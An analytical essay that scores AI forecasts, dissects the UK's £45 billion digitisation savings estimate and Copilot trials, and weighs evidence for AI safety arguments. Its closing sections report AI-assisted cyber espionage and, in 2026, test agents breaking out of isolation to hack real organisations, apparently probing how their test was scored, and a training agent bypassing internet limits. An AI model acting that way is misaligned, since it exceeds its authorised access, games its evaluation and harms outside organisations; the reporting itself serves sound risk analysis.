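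In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate of the pace to 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses about 75% for his own forecast. Part of the increase may come from a change in which predictions were scored. The group removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, at least one of which had missed badly. It had predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The group also dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power and split the research speed-up into separate public and internal estimates. Removing expired predictions makes sense for tracking current progress, but the 65% and 75% estimates are based on different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress sped up.

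The biggest error in the new grading was about public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. One of the authors later suggested that they perhaps should have left this category out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good reason to exclude it from a test of timelines, but the suggestion came after the miss, and leaving the category out would have brought the forecast dates closer. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that people were paying more attention, since the authors mostly meet people who follow AI. An author agreed that readers who knew nothing else should also trust the survey more.

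Forecasters who grade themselves choose the questions, the evidence and how to average the grades, and each choice can favour them even if they are honest. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by publishing its individual grades and admitting clear misses. In the scenario, China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and the group concluded that this had apparently not happened. It also graded some predictions that were easy to get right, including a long description of how companies train AI that, by its own account, was already true at publication. Sarma and colleagues want outside bodies to test influential forecasting models against results, as happens in climate modelling. Someone else could at least regrade the same 15 predictions and see whether the result changes.

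### Who writes 90% of the code?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first statement has a number and a deadline of September 2025. The second describes only a possibility, so no result could prove it false.

Both changed within days. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took the first to mean 90% of all code produced, and a photo caption beside his report gave the prediction without the "may".

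Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, so it is fair to score his own company and the industry separately. The most detailed outside check on his company came seven months after the forecast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI wrote around 50% of the lines merged (accepted into a shared codebase) at Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate draws partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check it fully.

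Amodei had by then told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research criticises him for not clearly correcting his first answer, and notes that he had an incentive to make his forecast look right. It also thinks AI's share of the code would be closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, even scripts that are run once and discarded. Anthropic has since said that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

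The industry was much further from 90%. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports that AI wrote about 30% of merged code in the first quarter of 2026, a year after the forecast. DX asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. Their estimates may be wrong, but not by enough for the true figure to be 90%.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a more careful study published in *Science*, trained software to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub. Its abstract states that AI "currently" writes an estimated 29% of such functions in the United States. But *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, published by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, dates that share to the end of 2024. The 29% therefore predates Amodei's forecast and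 can't refute it. The study also estimates that AI raised developers' output by only 3.6%, so a large share of AI-written code need not mean a large gain in output.

| What "the code" means | Closest evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | Wrong on the date |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Perhaps nearer 90% in October 2025 | Uncertain |
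| Merged code across the industry | About 30% in early 2026 | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Every line that anyone or any AI generates | No reliable count | Can't be scored |

The last row accounts for some of the disagreement. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a commentary on the forecast, argued that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. This is possible even if AI writes only 30% of merged code, because it can produce a great deal of code that nobody keeps. A grader in an online discussion of Amodei's forecast scored it false "in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts, since a simple script can print endless lines. Someone replied that lines are still the natural measure of an amount of code. The reply is right about what "amount of code" ordinarily means, but a measure that anyone can easily inflate is a poor basis for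 a forecast about work.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised that people stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Critics usually quote only the five-year figure, but the ten years have now passed too.

Hinton's forecast about AI's capability came partly true. AI can match specialists at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan, and most of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised are for radiology. But radiologists also compare scans with a patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis,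 and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower claim is more defensible, but it doesn't support his advice, because a hospital that stopped training radiologists would also have lost people who do the rest of the job.

A forecast may be only partly fulfilled by its deadline, as happened with driverless cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. By 2017 Google's sister company Waymo was giving rides to selected residents of Phoenix, Arizona, but with a safety driver in the car. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Brin was right if a supervised trial counts; if it doesn't, his date was three years too early. Elon Musk's forecast is easier to score. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and in 2020 it had none.

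Use has grown quickly since then, with Waymo reporting more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, a rate of about 21 million a year. Musk's failed promise was good evidence against his timing, but anyone who took it as proof that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong. Waymo's rides do not make Musk's forecast correct, because it was about a different company, a different year and a specific number of cars.

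### When forecasters expected too little

Forecasts can also underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament that included questions about AI. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, and says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

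The panel's forecasts of adoption cannot be scored yet. Its median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. The panel's errors on benchmarks are weak evidence that these forecasts are too low, because adoption also depends on prices, regulators and employers.

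The 2025 survey is more useful for comparing the two kinds of forecast, because the same people answered both.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
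| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters mostly expected AI to advance quickly, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which put the three companies' revenue at $4.7 billion when the total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

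### Do capability and deployment forecasts fail differently?

People may expect too little of AI's abilities and too much of its use. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 fits this pattern. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the later scenario, lists the forecast's errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected didn't happen.

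The other cases fit less neatly. Capability forecasts were too high for SWE-bench scores and too low for Cybench scores. Of the five sets of forecasts about use, four overestimated the pace of change (radiologists, robotaxis, code across the industry and propaganda) and one underestimated it (revenue). If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five would still go in the same direction 37.5% of the time.

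The five cases are also a poor sample. Hinton's and Musk's forecasts are famous because they failed so visibly, while adoption forecasts that come true get little attention. The firms in the Census Bureau's survey forecast adoption accurately, but they were describing their own plans for the next six months, whereas Musk was promoting a product. The difference in accuracy may depend more on who was forecasting, and how far ahead, than on whether the subject was capability or use.

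Revenue doesn't fit the pattern partly because a few heavy spenders can push it far above forecasts while most workplaces change little.

The survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. Forecasters made larger errors on revenue and public concern than on most of the benchmarks, though those two errors went in opposite directions. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. If that is the reason, forecasts of use should improve as surveys such as the Census Bureau's build up longer records. The surveys for 2026 and 2027 will be a first test of this.

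## A worked check: the UK government's £45 billion savings estimate

Even when a forecast has no date and so can't be scored, readers can trace it to its source and label what supports each part. In January 2025 the British government estimated that fully digitising public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. Ministers and officials have since described the sum as money the public sector is missing, a jackpot and an estimate of opportunity. Six months before the government's estimate, a think tank founded by the former prime minister Tony Blair had published a similar figure of £41 billion for AI.

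### A fifth of public workers' time

*The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, covers nearly 6 million employees, whose wages came to £240 billion in 2022–23. The calculation has five steps.

1. GPT-4 rated tasks from the American catalogue O\*NET. The result was that software, or hardware such as sensors and robots, could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks.
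2. The institute turned this into time and got a fifth of all working hours.
3. It left out 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, such as doctors, nurses and care workers, assuming that AI would reduce their unpaid overtime and not their numbers. That lowered the saving to a sixth.
4. A sixth of the wage bill is about £40 billion. The institute's own figure is £41 billion a year, "if AI were used to its fullest possible extent".
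5. Subtracting about £4 billion a year in running costs leaves £37 billion.

Step 4 produces cash only if the government cuts about a million jobs. The institute acknowledges this and suggests spending the money on more frontline staff as an alternative. A minister who promises both a lower wage bill and more nurses from the same hours is counting those hours twice.

Critics objected to step 1. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reports that the researchers used ChatGPT after deciding that basing a prediction on expert interviews would be too hard. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random.

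That criticism is too harsh for averages over many tasks. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely for whole occupations than for single tasks, though agreement doesn't make the ratings accurate. The institute also applied American job descriptions to British hospitals, councils and ministries. A real test would require timing public-sector workers with and without the tools.

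The institute's estimates matter partly because, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*, it belongs to an external group that the Treasury set up to advise on expanding AI use in the public sector.

### How the £45 billion adds up

The government attributes its figure to different work. *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides it into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, which is consistent with "over £45 billion". The total is close to the institute's £41 billion, but neither figure confirms the other because the institute counted only wages, while the government included savings from reducing fraud and delivering services more cheaply.

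Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes the method, which Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained in a note to a parliamentary committee in April 2025. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government technology unit, analysed central government, the NHS and the police. Officials then scaled the result up to the whole public sector.

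Scaling up assumes that a similar share of work can be automated in the rest of the public sector. Councils employ social workers and refuse collectors, whose work is very different from a tax official's. The size of the extrapolation is also unclear, because DSIT, in its answer, described the original analysis as covering only the civil service. The civil service has a little over 500,000 staff, less than a tenth of public employees.

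Clark's note gives £72 billion as the upper bound for the £36 billion part, which would raise the total to £82 billion. The government calls £36 billion the lower, conservative estimate. But both ends of the range are estimates of potential gains, and neither allows for departments adopting the technology slowly or for it working badly, so even the lower figure is little guide to likely savings.

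The note sets no timeframe beyond "the long term". If gains rise by the same amount each year, reach £45 billion in year five and stay there, they total £360 billion over the first ten years. If they take 20 years to reach £45 billion, the ten-year total is £124 billion. The note also omits the costs. DSIT wrote that "substantial, bespoke investment" would be necessary and that officials were still working out how much.

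Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but "a guess", because the gains are hard to measure. She expected some easy savings, followed by many smaller projects that might take a year and a half to save 1% while keeping skilled people from other work. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had saved the £45 billion. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected to the estimate's lack of a timeframe and its use of "extrapolations and assumptions".

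The Treasury's treatment of the figure is a useful check, because a finance ministry that expected the money would have reason to plan around it. A peer asked whether the official forecasts published in March 2025 included the £45 billion. Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, replied for the Treasury that the figure represented long-term potential benefits, and that the independent Office for Budget Responsibility was responsible for judging the fiscal effects. When an MP asked why the June 2025 Spending Review had left the figure out, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". He also said that all departments would deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. That target is much smaller, but it can be checked because it has a date.

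### From "could" to "miss" and back to "opportunity"

The wording changed as the figure spread. The January 2025 review said "full potential digitisation" could save £45 billion. The headline of the government's press release, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, presented those possible savings as a current loss. Dunton (2025), in *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, reports that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the sum a jackpot for the public sector, but with an "if" attached. Computer Weekly's account refers to "a £45bn jackpot" without the "if", under a headline about a "savings target".

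By May 2026 the government was more careful, presenting £45 billion as a maximum rather than a minimum. Its 2025 estimate was "over £45 billion", but in the House of Lords, Lloyd (2026, *Public Sector*) put the potential gains at "up to £45 billion", including "up to £36 billion" from simplifying and automating delivery.

Lloyd added that CDDO's initial analysis found AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31%, and then wrote that "this is an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". "This" may refer only to the 31%, but the £36 billion comes from the same office's work, so the description fits both. She didn't define the baseline. If the £36 billion were 31% of it, the baseline would be about £116 billion, less than half of the public-sector wage bill. Applying the 31% to all public spending would give a far larger, unsupported saving.

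### What the Copilot trials measured

While officials were estimating potential savings, several departments were testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 12 organisations gave out 20,000 licences and users saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

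The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a band for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each band, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour. The trial had no comparison group without Copilot. The service advises reading self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

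The survey was answered by 7,115 people, or 36% of those with a licence, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These measures differ, because someone who tried Copilot in October and gave up would count as a user in the survey. The average saving would be about 18 minutes if the people who didn't answer saved half as much as those who did, and 9 minutes if they saved nothing.

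The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a smaller saving in its published evaluation, an average of 19 minutes a day per user across eight routine tasks. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 staff took part between October 2024 and March 2025, all in central office roles. The trial did not include frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so multiplying 19 minutes by DWP's whole workforce would be a mistake. DWP reports statistically significant improvements in efficiency, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show what people did with the time they saved.

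The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) asked Copilot users to keep diaries, and also observed some tasks because diaries depend on people's own estimates. Its researchers interviewed 13 people with Copilot and a control group of six without it. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot*, they found small time savings in most uses, the largest in written tasks. Scheduling and generating images took longer than before, usually because the output was poor or people only attempted the task when they had the tool.

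DBT "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", and people in the control group noticed no improvement among colleagues with Copilot. This doesn't show that Copilot had no effect, because six people are too few to rule one out and an office worker may not notice a colleague getting 5% more done. DBT (2025) also reports that satisfaction was high and that its staff were still evaluating value for money.

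These three results are not independent, because DWP and DBT also took part in the cross-government trial. A trial at the tax office, HMRC, may have had the strongest design. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”*, an article critical of a different Copilot study, reports that HMRC assigned people to groups at random and found a saving of about 12 minutes a day.

Multiplying minutes a day by the number of working days, then dividing by 60 and by the hours in a working day, gives days a year. The table uses 225 working days of seven and a half hours and includes the Tony Blair Institute's estimate for comparison.

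| Source | Minutes a day | Share of the day | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, as Office Watch reports it | 12 | 2.7% | 6 |
| DWP | 19 | 4.2% | 9.5 |
| Government Digital Service | 26 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Tony Blair Institute, a fifth of working time | 90 | 20% | 45 |

Each row assumes that the saving continues all year, though the longest of the dated trials lasted six months.

The trials give a rough sense of how ambitious the £36 billion is. If every public worker saved 26 minutes a day, and the government cut its wage spending in proportion, it would save 5.8% of £240 billion, or about £14 billion. That is less than 40% of the £36 billion, and it assumes far too much of Copilot, since firefighters and care workers spend little of their day using office software. But the comparison doesn't refute the £36 billion, because that figure also covers systems built to automate particular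 services, and the trials tested an office assistant from 2024. AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

### From saved minutes to saved money

Published calculations tend to treat time saved as if it were already money or staff. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases, repeats the 26-minute figure without mentioning that users estimated it themselves. It equates the saving with giving 1,130 people a full year back. That number is consistent with all 20,000 licence holders saving 13 days each, assuming 230 working days in a year. If only the survey respondents saved 13 days each, the result would be about 400. The 26-minute figure could now enter new business cases and reach readers who never see the survey.

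Estimating a cash saving requires more facts than the trials supply. A hypothetical department buys 10,000 Copilot licences at £277.20 each per year, the list price that Verdict, a technology news site, gives for around late 2024. Each full-time post costs the department £50,000.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of the licences | £2.77 million a year |
| Staff who use Copilot, at 80% | 8,000 |
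| Time saved, at 13 days each | 104,000 days, or the time of 462 full-time staff |
| Value of that time | £23.1 million |
| Change in spending if no posts go | £2.77 million more |
| Posts the department must remove to cover the licences | 56 |

The saved time is worth about eight times the cost of the licences, but the department spends more than before until it cuts something from its budget. Removing 56 posts would require 12% of the saved time, or 26% if staff saved 12 minutes a day.

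The saved time is also hard to turn into budget savings. About 17 people must each save 26 minutes to free up one working day, and they may have different jobs in different buildings. A manager can remove a post only if other staff can take over its work. This is easier in a call centre, where everyone does similar work, than in a policy team.

To show that Copilot had saved money, the department would need to publish what it paid, how many staff used the tool and how often, and how much work they finished compared with similar staff without it. It would also need to name the posts, overtime or contracts it had ended because of the tool, and subtract the cost of training, security and maintenance. Saved time can be valuable even if it hasn't been shown to save money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, did research with social workers who used transcription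 tools. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* describes the possible benefits, which included better care as well as faster transcripts. A department can argue for those benefits directly, but it can't also count the hours saved as a budget cut.

The government's newer estimate for the civil service, in the April 2026 framework, separates cost reductions from productivity gains. It gives £6.3 billion a year in potential savings, of which only £1.1 billion (17%) is cost reductions and £5.2 billion is productivity gains. The Government Digital Service had a language model rate more than 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 civil service job descriptions. British job descriptions suit the purpose better than an American catalogue, but the ratings still measure only potential. The service has put its method on GitHub for departments to use.

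The figures also appear to contain an error. The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour of a civil servant's time worth £1,000. At £25 an hour, £5.2 billion would buy 208 million hours.

### Questions from Parliament

In March 2026, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending gives value for money, wrote to the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary about the 26-minute figure (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). He asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" number. He presumed it was an average of self-reported savings and might not represent the time actually saved. The Government Digital Service had published the answer nine months earlier, and it supports what he presumed.

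He also asked how officials would turn saved time into benefits for the public sector, and whether those benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, cybersecurity and maintenance. He wanted a plan for dealing with poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of digital skills, and complained that the government's roadmap had little detail on how and when the gains would come.

DSIT's permanent secretary replied on the deadline, 23 March, and Parliament published DSIT's *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) on 20 April. A further letter in May dealt with skills. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks Parliament, DSIT plans to raise digital staff from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030, partly through 2,000 apprenticeships. Beyond the Vote also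 reports that a week later DSIT postponed most of its deadlines for carrying out the committee's earlier AI recommendations from early 2026 to that autumn or later. Some of the work that could make the savings possible is running late, though the delays don't show that the savings are impossible.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to which Clark had sent her note, published *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, also titled *Rewiring the state* (2026), the report found that the government lacks a detailed, measurable plan. The summary lists four barriers to digital government: old systems, dependence on a few suppliers, reliance on foreign providers and hype, with "unsupported £45bn productivity claims" as the example of hype. The committee wants departments to disclose their digital spending and report each year on what that spending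 achieves. The government's response was due by 20 July 2026, though the recommendations are not binding, as Local Government Lawyer notes.

Calling the £45 billion figure "unsupported" is fair if it is a claim about money the government will save. As an estimate of potential savings, it has some support, because officials analysed part of the public sector. In April 2025 they promised to publish a more detailed method, and Clark's note mentioned plans for peer-reviewed findings. These publications would let outsiders check the scaling, the step that most needs checking.

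### Labelling the chain

The table applies the four labels to each link. Officials extended the result from some organisations to others, not along a measured trend, so none of the links is an extrapolation in the sense used here, although Onwurah used that word.

| Link | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI could partly automate over 40% of public workers' tasks | Assumption | GPT-4 rated the tasks, and nobody timed the work |
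| AI could save £41 billion a year in wages | Aspiration | It requires the fullest possible use and about a million job cuts, and comes from an institute that campaigns for the change |
| AI could reduce baseline spending by 31% | Assumption | It is an internal estimate with an undefined baseline |
| Automation across the public sector is worth £36 billion a year | Assumption | Officials applied results from part of the public sector to the rest |
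| Full digitisation could bring £45 billion a year | Aspiration | It is an estimate of potential, with no date or cost, from a government that wants it to come true |
| The public sector is missing £45 billion a year | Aspiration | The present tense adds no evidence |
| Copilot users saved 26 minutes a day | Observation of users' own estimates | 36% of licence holders answered, with no comparison group |
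| Copilot users save 13 days a year | Assumption | It requires a three-month result to hold all year |
| DBT found no evidence of higher productivity | Observation | The evaluation was small and could have missed an effect |
| Departments will save at least 5% by 2028–29 | Aspiration | It is a target, though one with a number and a date |

How much the weak labels matter depends on the decision. The government would still have a case for replacing old computer systems without the £45 billion, because outages and cyberattacks threaten the NHS and other services. But a budget that relied on the £45 billion to pay for tax cuts or new hospitals would have a shortfall if the savings didn't appear.

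## Checking how much deployment a safety argument needs

The £45 billion estimate holds only if most of the public sector uses AI, because the savings would come out of millions of people's working hours. Many arguments about the dangers of AI require far less use. For example, a spy who breaks into a ministry with an AI system's help needs only one account. A low adoption rate can therefore refute a savings estimate without weakening a safety argument, so a reader has to know how much use an argument requires before counting adoption figures against it.

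| Argument | Use it needs | What is on record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few people misuse AI to do serious harm | One capable system and a few people who can get at it | State-linked and criminal groups have broken into organisations with AI's help; a trial found no clear benefit to novices doing laboratory biology |
| AI agents take harmful actions that nobody authorised | Agents that can reach outside systems, even if only during their developer's tests | Agents broke into several outside organisations during tests |
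| AI speeds up AI research until capabilities outrun control | Internal deployment at one or a few AI companies | Developers' own figures on code and research, with little outside checking |
| People gradually lose influence as institutions hand decisions to AI | Deep reliance across firms, governments and culture | Delegation of particular tasks, mostly under supervision |

An invented example shows the usual mistake: "Only a quarter of American firms use AI, so it is too early to worry about catastrophe." The adoption figure is sound, and it does count against the claim that institutions have already handed their decisions to AI, but it has almost no bearing on misuse, unauthorised agents or AI research. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake: "Spies already use AI to break into ministries, so people are losing control of their institutions." This uses evidence for an argument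 that requires very little deployment to support one that requires a great deal.

### Misuse by a few people

Adoption has a small effect on misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in ten million of them wanted to do serious harm, that would be 70 people. Halving the number of users would leave 35, which may still be enough to cause serious harm. Misuse depends more on what each of them can do with AI that they couldn't do without it, which researchers call uplift. A claim about misuse therefore needs evidence that people with bad intentions used AI and that it helped them.

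Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

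If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic is also an interested source, since it sells AI and concludes from the case that security teams should experiment with AI for defence. But reporting that the attackers used its own product does not promote that product. The intrusions were observed, while the 80 to 90% is Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the tactical work, not of the whole campaign.

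Later cases suggest that such use has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The hackers ranged from state services to individuals. In one campaign, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. WDBO reports that Anthropic also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, which is evidence of attempts but far from evidence that anyone made a weapon.

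Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse". It picked the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that the harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens are limited.

The share of serious cases among banned accounts can rise even if the number of serious offenders doesn't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. If 100 serious and 200 minor offenders entered the data in the first half, and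 100 serious and 80 minor ones in the second, the serious share would also rise from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more accounts asking for help with live operations. Their risk score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded.

### The 80% of ransomware attacks

Anyone who wants a share of all attacks has to find out for each attack whether AI played a part, which is difficult. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, appeared to have done it. Its summary states that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data or threaten to publish them, and demand payment.)

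In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues instead attribute 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to groups they label "AI-enabled". They list eight such groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. So they decided whether each group used AI, then counted every attack by the groups that did. If a group used a chatbot once to edit an email, all its attacks that year would count toward the 80%.

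The result depends almost entirely on how a few groups are labeled. LockBit, the most active group, accounts for 815 attacks. Removing its AI label lowers the share from 81% to 52%, and removing RansomHub's as well lowers it to 32%. The two decimal places in "80.83%" come from the count of attacks and don't measure confidence that these groups used AI.

Security researchers criticized the paper once they noticed it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, as saying that the paper claims without any evidence that almost every major group uses AI, and that the claim is untrue. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. The second point is hard to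 reconcile with the paper's title, which already gives a measurement.

The withdrawal removes the evidence for the "80%" figure but doesn't weaken the argument about misuse, which never depended on most criminals using AI. The espionage campaign would be just as serious if no ransomware gang used AI.

### A trial of uplift in biology

Evidence of uplift is much rarer than evidence of use. AI models score well on written biology tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The most direct test of uplift in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), checked whether models that score well on written tests also help novices do better laboratory work.

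Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. On the main measure, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

This null result is easy to overstate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts in a companion survey had forecast 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the AI group's success rate runs from roughly a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded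 with AI and 55% without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a modest one. Its result may overstate the risk of real misuse in some ways and understate it in others. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. The models ran without the safety filters that block such questions for the public. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and people with more practice might get more out of it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the hands-on work. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues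 warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also measured AI's average effect on participants, but an argument about misuse depends on its effect on exceptional people. If AI made one novice in 100 dangerous and did nothing for the rest, a trial of 153 people would almost certainly not detect the effect.

### Agents that act without authorisation

Unlike misuse, harm from an agent that acts beyond its instructions doesn't require a person with bad intentions. The agent needs only a task and access to something it can damage, and in 2026 several agents had both before any customer was involved.

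In the largest incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April.

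Incidents have also happened during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, ran its tests inside a full simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model, with its hacking safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

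| Event in 2026 | Setting | Effect outside the developer | What it documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test | Break-in at a real company | Observation of harm |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests | Break-ins at three real organisations | Observation of harm |
| Questions to an outside chatbot | Training | Unauthorised contact with a real service | Observation of unauthorised action |
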